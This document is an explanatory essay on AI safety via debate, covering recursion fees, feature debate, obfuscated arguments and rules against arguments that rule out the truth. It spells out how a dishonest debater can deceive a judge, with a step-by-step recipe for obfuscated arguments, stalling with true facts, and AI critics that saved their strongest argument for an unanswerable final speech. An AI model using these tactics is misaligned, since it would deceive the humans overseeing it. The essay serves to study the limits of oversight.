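Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium. A liar does best if its copies agree with one another but the opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict them. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move but have no secret way to coordinate. Anything that helps a player predict a teammate also helps it predict an opponent. If the game has no equilibrium, arguments that honesty wins at equilibrium would not apply directly, and training might not converge.

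### Looping, and a price for choosing the subject

Someone still has to decide which claim the next round is about, and a judge who made that choice would only be guessing. If the rules pick one debater at random each time to choose, the liar can ask the same question whenever its turn comes, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can check. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a procedure that always ends in a draw is useless.

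Barnes and Christiano's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. After each round, both debaters say whether they will do this. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, the choice goes to one of them at random.

The fee is worth paying only for a debater who expects to find a mistake. Suppose that a win is worth 1, a draw is worth 0 and each choice costs *f*. If the liar's error lies *d* rounds down, an honest debater who pays every time ends up with

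1 − *df*,

which is better than a draw as long as *f* is less than 1/*d*. For an error ten rounds down, the fee has to be below 0.1. A liar facing an honest argument has no error to find. After *k* rounds of repeating itself it has lost *kf*, and it still has nothing to show the judge.

The same fee may discourage a debater from saving its best argument for the last speech, when nobody can reply. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes AI critics that learned to do this in a recent training experiment. Policy debate prevents this by banning new arguments from the final speeches. Elasky instead suggested recursion payments, which would let the opponent buy another round to answer.

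These payments assume that the honest debater knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can construct arguments whose errors the honest debater can't locate, and they had no rule against such arguments.

### When debaters can only reveal facts

Kovařík and Carey showed that a dishonest debater can gain by choosing what is argued about even if nobody can lie, evade or equivocate. In their games, which they call feature debate, the answer to a question depends on some of the world's features, and each debater truthfully reveals one feature in each of *N* rounds. The judge then works out how likely each answer is, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief scores higher. The only flaw in the judge's reasoning is that it treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring that the debaters selected them.

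Suppose a claim is true only if *K* separate facts all hold, and to the judge each fact is as uncertain as a coin toss. If they do all hold, the honest debater has to reveal every one of them. After it has revealed *n*, the judge believes the claim with probability

(1/2)^(*K* − *n*).

The truth is guaranteed to win only if the debate has at least as many rounds as there are relevant facts. With one round fewer, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows. For a claim that needs ten facts, the judge's belief is still only 1/16 after six rounds, and the liar can keep it low just by talking about something else.

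Recursion removes most of this burden, because repeated halving soon leads to a single disputed fact, as in the prime-counting game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that if the answer depends on all *n* inputs, the number of bits the judge must read grows at least in proportion to log *n*. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their model leaves out broad claims that a debater must then stand by, and that such claims would often settle a question faster.

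#### Stalling

In feature debate, a liar can also use true facts to waste the honest debater's time. Kovařík and Carey add two features to a question: an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. At the start, neither affects the judge's belief, because the problem almost certainly doesn't exist. Then the liar reveals that the problem does exist, and the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero. The honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix, which only restores the judge's earlier belief.

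In the holiday debate, Bob might truthfully report that the main runway at Alice's airport in Alaska is closed. Alice then has to explain that her flight uses another runway, and she has made no progress in showing that Alaska is the better choice.

The liar can repeat this with as many problems as the question allows, and some may take several facts to explain away. If the true answer rests on *K* facts and the liar raises *d* problems that each take *k* facts to answer, the honest debater needs *K* + *dk* turns. With five facts and three problems that take four facts each, the liar needs three turns and the honest debater needs 17. A judge who runs out of patience before then keeps a misleading first impression.

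Other questions keep the judge uncertain or wrong until the end. Suppose the answer depends on whether the number of true facts is odd or even. One missing fact can always reverse the answer, so a judge who thinks each fact is equally likely to be true or false learns nothing about the answer until the last one is revealed. If the judge instead expects each fact to be false and the debaters keep revealing true ones, the judge changes their answer each time and is confident in every new one. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such cases by asking whether reversing the speaking order would change the payoffs a lot. If it would, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth.

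#### Conditions that favour the truth

A debate can come close to the truth without revealing everything if each fact is independent evidence. The judge can then multiply the odds by a fixed factor for each fact, whatever else the debaters have revealed. Each side does best by presenting its strongest evidence, and speaking last gives no advantage.

Even then, a short debate can favour the liar. Suppose the odds start at even, the true answer has twenty facts that each double the odds in its favour, and the false answer has three that each multiply the odds in its favour by ten. After three rounds the odds are 8 to 1,000, or 125 to 1 against the truth. With all the evidence in, they are more than 1,000 to 1 in its favour. If both debaters lead with their best evidence, a judge who knows how many facts remain can tell whether the result might still change. Here, each of the honest side's remaining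 17 facts can at most double the odds, but together they could multiply them by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, which is enough to overturn the result. The judge should therefore not trust it yet, but could safely stop early if the remaining evidence could not close the gap.

The truth also does well if the importance of each fact has a known limit. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature on the list can matter at most half as much as the one before. If *L* is the most that the answer could vary, the error after *N* rounds is at most

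*L* / 2^⌊√*N*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. After 16 rounds the error is at most a sixteenth of *L*, and after 100 rounds it is less than a thousandth.

Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates meet these conditions. They suggest that the pros and cons of a car are reasonably close to independent evidence, and that answers from separate survey respondents are closer still. A legal or scientific argument meets neither condition if one missing step makes all the others worthless.

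## False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano called the false arguments they had no rule against "obfuscated arguments". Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, so they know that some step is wrong, but neither can say which. Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best move in a debate might take too much computation to find. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating physics in ordinary language could often create this situation, and that it looked much like honest argument.

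### A number whose factors nobody can name

In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example, the debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large secret primes.

A test can show that a number has factors without finding any of them. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*n* − 1) by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so we know that 91 isn't prime without having to find its factors, 7 and 13. The honest debater applies a more reliable test of this kind to RSA-2048 and backs it with a two-step proof. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is always right when it finds that a number has factors.

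The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. To object to the right claim every time, it would have to factor the number. The smaller factor lies below the square root of RSA-2048, in a range of roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers. A debater who always knew which half of a range held that factor could find it by halving the range about 1,024 times. Barnes told Filan that nobody can assume AI debaters will solve arbitrary hard computational problems, even if they are very capable.

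Barnes and Christiano's rules let the honest debater say that the first claim has an even chance of being true and that, if the first is true, the second is certainly false. This is accurate, but it gives the judge nothing to check. The liar can also answer the honest proof in the same way, by saying that it contains a mistake too well hidden to find.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular lie would succeed. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, but the fact that nobody has found a factor means very little. They worry more about questions where the two arguments look alike, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

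### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is false. If nobody knows which, checking one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Checking *k* different steps has a *k*/1,000 chance, so an even chance takes 500 checks. In the prime-counting game, Bob could have found one error among about a thousand numbers in ten halvings, because he knew the true counts. A debater who has to guess has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about one in a thousand, of choosing the right half ten times in a row. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise concludes that the opponent can do no better than guess at random.

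Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true, and a dishonest opponent says that one of them is false but that it can't find which. Every check the judge makes will succeed. With the obfuscated argument, almost every check succeeds too. If the judge starts out thinking the two cases equally likely and finds no error in *k* steps, the probability that the argument is sound is

1 / (1 + (1 − *k*/1,000)).

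| Steps checked, all of them true | Judge's confidence that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 500 | 67% |
| 889 | 90% |

No procedure can do much better if the only way to test a step is to ask for a human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves this even for a judge who sees the whole argument and has an honest debater's help. This judge needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*n* checks to keep the error rate at or below *ε* for an argument with *n* joint steps. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 10%, that is 800 checks.

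Arguments that can survive a few errors are much easier to check. In an example from the same paper, a claim counts as true if most of the published studies on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, and Alice says that 66 are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 are, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and checking one at random exposes her about a quarter of the time. If she says that exactly 50 are, a single bad study is enough to overturn the claim, and a random check may find it only 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano drew the same distinction in 2020, concluding that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

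### The recipe

A liar doesn't need number theory to build an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for a debater who has to defend a given answer:

1. Choose a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would really support the answer if the judge accepted it.
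3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend both of these statements in the same way, and keep going.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated substantial false claims that it is allowed to assume. With enough of these claims, it can easily support a false conclusion.

The liar does not need to know which step of the argument is false, and is better off not knowing. The two debaters are meant to be copies of one model, so the opponent would probably know about any flaw the liar did.

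The method can be made exact in formal logic. Let *F* be the false conclusion and *A* a statement that neither debater can settle. The expression *A* ⇒ *F* means "if *A*, then *F*", and it is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. The liar claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. The liar then supports *A* with another unsettled statement *B*, by claiming *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. It supports *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way with a third statement, *C*. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false:

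| If *A* is | and | the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| true | *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| true | *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| false | *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| false | *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |

If *A*, *B* and *C* are each as uncertain as a coin toss, each of the four claims has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Each further level doubles the number of claims, so ten levels give 1,024 claims, of which only one is false.

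### Argument trees about physics

Barnes and Christiano believed that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published three, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree of questions, and each question has an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the lower questions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question above them. Somewhere in the tree, either a dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one or the implication fails. The researchers saw no easy way to find this flaw without reading the whole tree, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained it.

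They also started writing out honest arguments for comparison, and these grew just as unwieldy. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. Another had more than 20 nodes with only one branch followed to its end, and its writer admitted that the honest side would probably lose if the judge examined a particular node. The argument there needed restructuring, although the conclusion was true.

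In the honest trees, the widest disagreement at the end of a branch was between near-certainty and 96%. Such a small gap can still decide the debate, because doubts accumulate when every step has to hold. If 17 independent steps are each 96% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 0.96¹⁷, or about one half. A dishonest critic can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion by being slightly less sure of each step than the honest debater is, without calling any step false.

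To settle a disagreement of this kind, the judge has to be extremely sure of its own opinion. Barnes and Christiano couldn't simply award the win to the debater whose estimate looked better afterwards. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance and the liar says 99.99%, the liar will look better 98% of the time. They instead scored debaters by how strongly the outcome favours one set of probabilities over the other. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the critic says 96%. If the judge thinks the step is true with probability *p*, the two debaters' expected scores are equal when

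*p* × ln(0.999/0.96) = (1 − *p*) × ln(0.04/0.001),

which gives a *p* of about 98.9%. A judge who is 98% sure that the honest debater is right about this step would still favour the critic. Barnes and Christiano found that their judges would often have to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

The trees suggest that a liar could win this way, but they are weak evidence about how often. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the method works. The team had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that they were hard to fault, and Barnes didn't think others should necessarily be convinced. A commenter on their report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the trees, but the team hadn't tested this systematically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that obfuscation "emerged naturally"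 in these debates and is likely to recur in some settings. This fairly describes the team's experience, but it treats the debates as stronger evidence than Barnes did.

Barnes has since become more doubtful about the recipe. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that it may not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics. They could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments less fragile. Irving replied that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Such lies may be hard to construct in many fields, according to a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), because the liar has to spread the chance of error over many steps. This is easy with ranges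 of numbers, but someone lying about the meaning of a foreign text, for instance, might soon contradict themselves.

### Telling an obfuscated argument from an honest one

A judge could refuse to trust any long argument that depends on all of its steps. This would stop the liar, but also an honest debater whose argument looks like the unfinished physics trees, where an error in any one of many nodes could undermine the whole argument.

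Another possible sign is that the liar made up the argument for the debate and didn't reach its belief that way. But honest experts often do this too. An expert may have solved the problem with a concept or instinct that the judge doesn't share, and must then justify it or argue without it. Barnes and Christiano think there are far more cases where experts are entitled to 90% confidence than cases where they could, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson.

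The commenter who asked about other experts also suggested that the honest debater respond by debating whether the argument is of this kind. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater would struggle to justify its suspicion, because its only reason might be that it has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy.

Barnes gave Filan an example of where such a debate could lead. One debater says arguments from energy conservation usually work better than arguments from forces, and the other says the opposite. To settle this by recursion, they would have to argue about how well each approach did on the first half of all the problems they had learned from, then on half of those, and so on. A model that learns efficiently doesn't keep such a record, so the new debate also ends in a claim that neither side can check. Some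 subjects are also harder than others. Barnes thought a needlessly complicated argument about mechanics might look suspicious, but had no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looks like.

It may be more useful to ask whether the debaters would notice a false step. The two sides in the RSA-2048 debate differ in this respect. Debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but not whether a range contains a factor. In the 2025 comments, Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect this difference, because judges could then trust some long and fragile arguments.

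*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* sketches one such test. The honest debater secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of the opponent where the factors of the product lie. Because the honest debater knows the answer, it can show that the copy is wrong, and so that the opponent is only pretending it can solve such problems. But the copy could instead say that it doesn't know. That would count against the opponent only if the new problem were known to be as easy as the original, and the researchers couldn't find a way to make that comparison precise. Some problems also can't be set with a known answer, such as proof-of-work puzzles, in which the solver looks for an input that a scrambling function turns into a required kind of output. Producing such a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one.

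### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

The debaters in the PSPACE theorem have unlimited computing power, so they could factor RSA-2048. Real debaters would find this lie harder to refute than to tell, because the opponent needs the factors to refute a claim the liar can make in two short sentences.

Barnes and Christiano never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. They hoped that a model's own concepts would guide it through an enormous argument without writing it all out, but they came to see this as too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems with polynomial-length proofs that a polynomial-time checker, which may use randomness, can verify. Computer scientists believe that this class is much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP.

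In practice, the honest debater has to be able to write out its whole argument. Another commenter had proposed that each debater write a full argument at the start and that the opponent quote any passage that lacks support. One of the researchers answered that this works and is close to how they would run debates, but that it means giving up on arguments too long to write. Barnes and Christiano note that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write down their proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human judge look for errors.

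*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses how much less efficient this makes debate. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 1,000 steps that people can't follow, and each can be spelled out in 1,000 steps that they can follow. The full explanation takes a million steps. With recursion, the model writes its own 1,000 steps, the opponent picks one, and the model spells out only that one, for a total of 2,000. But if the opponent doesn't know which of the first 1,000 is false, it may need to see all of them spelled out, which brings the total back to a million. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies this problem as the main way a debate could reach a different verdict from the full argument.

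Barnes and Christiano described the problem as a possible "quantitative limitation" and didn't claim that debate is useless. Debate might still let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, as long as those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training. But they believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough.

A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. In terms borrowed from the theory of proofs, this keeps soundness (a false claim can be defeated) but gives up completeness (an honest defender of a true claim can win). Barnes wrote in 2025 that the problem had always been one of completeness. Later repairs haven't fully solved it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when a tiny error would make the argument fail, so it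 rejects both. The judge then loses some of what the model knows. Barnes gives an example from Christiano, in which a model has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. The model may be right about what a sentence means but have no compact argument for it.

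## A rule that no argument may rule out the truth

An obfuscated argument must contain at least one false step, so a rule that kept false steps out of the debate would block the argument without anyone having to find the flaw. Handfield and colleagues study debates under a rule of this kind, which forbids any argument that rules out the truth. The rule prevents the truth from being refuted, but errors may still go unrefuted.

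### Positions and arguments

The model builds on work by the philosopher Gregor Betz. Betz (2013), in *Debate Dynamics*, used computer simulations to ask whether exchanging arguments helps opponents to agree and brings them closer to the truth. The debaters argue about a fixed list of propositions, and each debater holds a position, which is a view on whether each proposition is true or false. The puzzle about the melting ice cube supplies three propositions, all true:

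- P1: The water level stays the same when the ice cube melts.
- P2: A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water.
- P3: Melting does not change the weight of the ice.

There are 2³ = 8 possible positions. If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", the truth is 111. Bob accepts P2 and P3 but thinks the water level will change, so his position is 011.

An argument has two premises and a conclusion, and it rules out any position on which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, "P2 and P3, therefore P1" rules out Bob's position. A position is tenable until an argument rules it out, and it then stays untenable for the rest of the debate.

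Bob might try the mirror image of this argument, "P2 and P3, therefore not P1". That would rule out 111, so the rule forbids it. Each of the eight positions has its own argument against it:

| Position | True beliefs | Argument that rules it out | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | P2 and P3, therefore not P1 | no |
| 011 | 2 | P2 and P3, therefore P1 | yes |
| 101 | 2 | P1 and P3, therefore P2 | yes |
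| 110 | 2 | P1 and P2, therefore P3 | yes |
| 001 | 1 | not P1, and P3, therefore P2 | yes |
| 010 | 1 | not P1, and P2, therefore P3 | yes |
| 100 | 1 | P1, and not P2, therefore P3 | yes |
| 000 | 0 | not P1, and not P2, therefore P3 | yes |

Debaters can word the same argument in several ways, so Handfield and colleagues count two arguments as the same if they rule out the same positions. This gives 8*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 different arguments for *n* propositions. The rule forbids exactly one in eight of them for any *n*.

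Handfield and colleagues call the permitted arguments "valid", but "truth-preserving" is a safer name, because such an argument need not be a good one. The rule allows any argument that has a true conclusion or a false premise. P2 and P3 help explain P1, but two unrelated facts about whales would also be allowed as premises. Bob may also argue "P3, and not P2, therefore not P1". The conclusion is false, but the argument is allowed because it rules out only 101, which is not the truth.

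### Where a refuted debater goes next

A debater whose position becomes untenable moves to the tenable position that requires the fewest changes of mind, and chooses at random if several are equally close. Suppose Alice, who holds the true position, opens the debate by refuting Bob. Three positions are one change away from 011. Bob can accept P1 and be right about everything, or he can keep his mistake and give up P2 or P3 instead, for instance by deciding that floating objects don't push aside their own weight after all. On average he ends up with

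(3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/3

true beliefs, when he started with two. A correct refutation has left him slightly worse informed on average. Handfield and colleagues think this makes some reluctance to change one's mind rational, because a refuted debater learns that its position was wrong but not which of the others is closer to the truth.

Much depends on the order of the arguments. If Alice first rules out 001 and 010, neither of which Bob holds, and then 011, which he does hold, the truth is the only position one step away, so he is certain to reach it with one change of mind. If she starts with 011 and then rules out 001 and 010, Bob has equal chances of ending up with three true beliefs, two or none. Handfield and colleagues describe the ideal partner as someone who patiently rules out the false positions first, though no strategy in their model can target positions so precisely.

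The debaters are certain to reach the truth only after arguments have ruled out all seven false positions. A debate can end long before that, because it has a fixed chance of stopping after each argument, or because neither debater has an argument left that it is willing to make.

### Strategies that speed up or stall a debate

In the model, a randomly chosen speaker argues on each turn. The speaker's strategy specifies one of four kinds of statement for the premises and one of the same four for the conclusion: those the speaker accepts, those the speaker rejects, those the opponent accepts, or those the opponent rejects. This makes sixteen strategies. A seventeenth, Exit, is to refuse to debate.

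Handfield and colleagues sort these strategies into four groups: bold, conservative, compromising and "refusenik". The table gives one strategy from each group, with Bob at 011 and Alice at 111.

| Group | Bob's premises | Bob's conclusion | Chance that Bob refutes himself this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | he accepts both | he rejects it | certain |
| Compromising | he accepts both | Alice accepts it | 1 in 3 |
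| Conservative | he accepts both | he accepts it | none |
| Refusenik | he rejects at least one | Alice accepts it | none |

The other bold strategy does the same to the opponent, by arguing from what the opponent believes to something the opponent denies. A bold argument always forces someone to change position, unless its target already holds the truth. Conservative arguments leave at least one debater safe, and refusenik arguments never make anyone change position. Bob could say "P1 and P2, therefore P3", which is a good argument, but it only rules out 110, a position nobody holds.

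Handfield and colleagues calculated exact results for three propositions by following all 2,816 combinations of tenable positions and debaters' positions. They measured success by collective accuracy, the average share of the two debaters' beliefs that are true. Accuracy was generally highest when at least one debater was bold, and much lower when both were conservative or both used refusenik strategies. It varied widely among pairs with a compromising debater and no bold one.

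Two conservative debaters, who each argue only from their own beliefs to their own beliefs, can get stuck. Suppose Bob now denies both P1 and P2, so that he stands at 001, while Alice holds the truth. Alice can rule out 011, 101 and 110, and Bob can rule out 011, 101 and 000. After that, their strategy allows neither of them a new argument. Four positions remain tenable, including Bob's, although he is still wrong about two of the three propositions.

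Betz's simulated debaters avoid such deadlocks because they make random arguments once their strategy runs out. Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, used strategies from Betz's work in a larger simulation with 50 debaters and 20 propositions. Each debate started with more than a million possible positions and ended when at most 16 were left. This took an average of 131 arguments when speakers used their own beliefs as both premises and conclusions, and 91 when they started from what another debater accepted and argued for something that debater did not accept. No position counts as the truth in this simulation, so it measures how fast arguments narrow the options but not whether they narrow them correctly.

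### The price of changing one's mind

Handfield and colleagues assume that debaters want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. A debater's payoff is

*u* = *w* · *v* − *d*,

where *v* is how many of its beliefs are true at the end, *d* is how many times it changed its mind about a proposition, and *w* is how much it cares about truth. At *w* = 3, a debater would accept up to three changes of mind for one more true belief.

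In a very short debate, the price is high. Suppose there is time for one argument, and the speaker boldly refutes its own position. Starting positions are random, so it begins with 1.5 true beliefs on average. One time in eight it already holds the truth and has no permitted argument to make. Otherwise it moves one step, which usually helps a debater who is mostly wrong and harms one who is mostly right. Over all the starting positions, the speaker gains 1/8 of a true belief and makes 7/8 of a change of mind. It comes out ahead only if

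*w*/8 > 7/8,

that is, if *w* is above 7. Longer debates are a better bargain, because each false position that disappears makes the next move more likely to end at the truth.

Handfield and colleagues looked for equilibria at different values of *w*. The table shows their results for debates with an 80% chance of continuing after each turn, which last four turns on average. Refusing to debate is also always an equilibrium, since a debater can do nothing against an opponent who has already refused.

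| Weight on truth (*w*) | Best for the pair | Equilibrium with an actual debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | both compromise | none |
| 3.5 | one bold, one compromises | one bold, one compromises in a way that is worse for the pair |
| 4.5 | one bold, one compromises | the same |
| 9.5 | both bold | both bold |

At the lowest weight, the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if both compromised, but each does better still by switching to conservative arguments, and in equilibrium they don't debate. Their beliefs then stay 50% accurate, the same as random guessing.

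At intermediate weights, one debater compromises and rarely has to give up its own beliefs, relying on its bold partner to rule out positions for both of them. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The pair is somewhat less accurate than two bold debaters.

Handfield and colleagues found that debaters' beliefs sometimes become less accurate as *w* rises, even though a higher *w* means that they care more about truth. This happens in a narrow range between refusing to debate and debating boldly, where no fixed pair of strategies is stable. Each debater has to vary its strategy at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, in proportions that leave the other indifferent between its own options.

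A simplified version shows how this can backfire. Suppose that engaging fully costs a debater one extra change of mind, and brings it one extra true belief only if its opponent argues helpfully, which happens with probability *q*. The debater is indifferent when

*wq* = 1, or *q* = 1/*w*.

The opponent must be helpful half of the time if *w* is 2, but only a quarter of the time if *w* rises to 4, and helping more often than that would end the balance. So when both debaters care more about truth, each helps the other less.

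When there were several equilibria, Handfield and colleagues usually assumed that the debaters would settle on the most accurate one. The fall in accuracy also appeared in the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, so it is not an effect of that assumption. But it depends on how much debaters dislike changing their minds, which Handfield and colleagues assumed and did not measure in people.

### When an argument against the truth gets through

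So far the rule has been assumed to block every forbidden argument. Handfield and colleagues also model the case where forbidden arguments get through at a rate *α*, by mistake or through deceit. A debater whose strategy offers only forbidden arguments makes one with probability *α* and otherwise passes.

This makes the bold strategy of arguing against one's own beliefs a weakness. Suppose both debaters use it and have reached 111 while some false positions are still tenable. The only arguments either can make are ones that would rule out the truth. If *α* is 10%, the chance that 111 stays tenable for ten more turns is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Once 111 is ruled out, neither debater can be right about all three propositions again, and further arguments can move them further from the truth.

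Without errors, two bold debaters were the most accurate pair for almost any length of debate. With errors, pairs that argued less were more accurate in long debates, because a deadlock at least stops the debaters from ruling out the truth. Errors also made debating less attractive. At substantial error rates, refusing to debate became the dominant strategy over much of the range that Handfield and colleagues tried, and only debaters who cared a lot about truth still debated.

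### Applying the model to liars

The debaters in this model don't know which position is true, and Handfield and colleagues write that the debaters "aren't trying to deceive each other". There is no judge or winner, and all that counts is what the debaters themselves believe at the end. Their interests partly coincide, whereas a debate before a judge is a zero-sum game. Across the whole range that Handfield and colleagues tested, outcomes that were good for one debater tended to be good for the other.

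Applying the model to deceit therefore extends it, and the equilibria don't carry over. The rule's effect on the positions still holds, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Suppose that Alice knows P1 is true and defends it, while Bob knows it too but defends the opposite. A judge accepts every permitted argument and waits until only one answer is left. P1 is true on four of the eight positions and false on the other four. Alice can rule out all of Bob's four positions with these arguments:

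1. P2 and P3, therefore P1.
2. P2, and not P3, therefore P1.
3. P3, and not P2, therefore P1.
4. Not P2, and not P3, therefore P1.

Bob can answer with the same premises and the conclusion "not P1", but only three times, because the rule forbids his version of the first argument. After three arguments each, the judge may be left with the truth and one false position, and no reason to prefer either. Alice can then decide the debate with a fourth argument, but Bob has none left. Four arguments are enough for her even if there are more than three propositions, since every position includes a claim about both P2 and P3.

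So the rule gives an honest debater the advantage, provided she knows which arguments to make and has time to make all four. But she has this advantage only because the rule protects the truth. If it protected 011 instead, Bob would have four arguments and Alice three.

If the judge instead behaves like the debaters in the model, Bob can also mislead the judge by choosing which truth to argue for. Suppose the judge accepts P1 and P2 but doubts P3. Bob can argue "P1 and P2, therefore P3". Every statement in this argument is true, but it makes the judge's position untenable, and there is a one-in-three chance that the judge responds by giving up P1.

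### A referee who already knows the answer

The main objection to the rule is that somebody has to enforce it. Suppose Bob argues "P2 and P3, therefore not P1" and a referee disallows it. The only reason to disallow an argument is that its premises are true and its conclusion is false, so everyone learns from the ruling that P1, P2 and P3 are all true, and the debate becomes unnecessary.

A judge with such a referee would never need the debaters. The judge could learn the truth about 20 propositions by sorting them into seven groups of three, using one proposition twice, and asking for rulings on the eight possible arguments in each group. The referee would disallow exactly one argument per group, the one that rules out the truth. If the first seven were approved, the judge would know that the eighth was forbidden, so each group would need at most seven rulings, and all seven groups at most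 49.

Handfield and colleagues use the rule as a baseline that stands for ideally rational debaters who respect logic, not as a proposal for real debates, and they relax it with the error rate *α*. But respect for logic would not be enough to keep debaters within the rule. The model treats the propositions as logically independent, so logic doesn't favour "P2 and P3, therefore P1" over "P2 and P3, therefore not P1". A debater could tell which of the two the rule allows only by knowing something about P1.

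A referee who knows logic but no facts could enforce a stricter rule that allows an argument only if its conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. Such an argument can never rule out the truth, but in this model it can't rule out anything else either, because no proposition on the list follows from any of the others.

In real debates, people can often make an argument valid by stating an unstated premise. Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, discusses someone who sees several yellow ducks on a pond and concludes that all the ducks there are yellow. The conclusion follows if one adds the premise that careful, repeated observation of some cases licenses a conclusion about all similar cases, but the opponent can then dispute that premise. The ice-cube argument likewise assumes that the cube is floating in fresh water. In salt water the level rises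 slightly as the ice melts, because the meltwater is less dense than the water around it. A referee can confirm that the expanded argument is valid, but not that the glass contains fresh water.

Debate can help a judge who doesn't know the answer only if its rules rely on checks the judge can carry out.

### Consistency is easier to check

Simulations in Betz's tradition use a rule that a computer can check by logic alone, without information about what is true. As Kopecky explains, debaters may add an argument as long as at least one position remains compatible with all the arguments so far.

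However, the rule favours neither truth nor error. With three propositions, the debaters can make any seven of the eight arguments, and the position that survives is the one nobody argued against. If they chose their arguments at random until one position was left, that position would be the truth one time in eight.

Knowing that P2 and P3 are true doesn't help the judge much. That leaves 111 and 011, and both "P2 and P3, therefore P1" and "P2 and P3, therefore not P1" are consistent with what the judge knows. The judge can't accept both, so whoever speaks first wins. The rule doesn't bring debaters together either. In Kopecky's simulations, every debater kept a consistent position and changed it only when an argument required it, yet their opinions generally became more polarised as they exchanged arguments.

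Medieval logicians had a whole genre of debate built on consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes a type of disputation that became widespread in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. In its best-studied form, called *positio*, an opponent puts forward a statement that may well be false, and a respondent agrees to uphold it. The opponent then proposes further statements one at a time, and the respondent has to concede, deny or doubt each one. Under the rules set out by the logician Walter Burley, the respondent must:

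- concede anything that follows from the original statement and the earlier answers
- deny anything that contradicts them
- answer everything else according to what he actually knows

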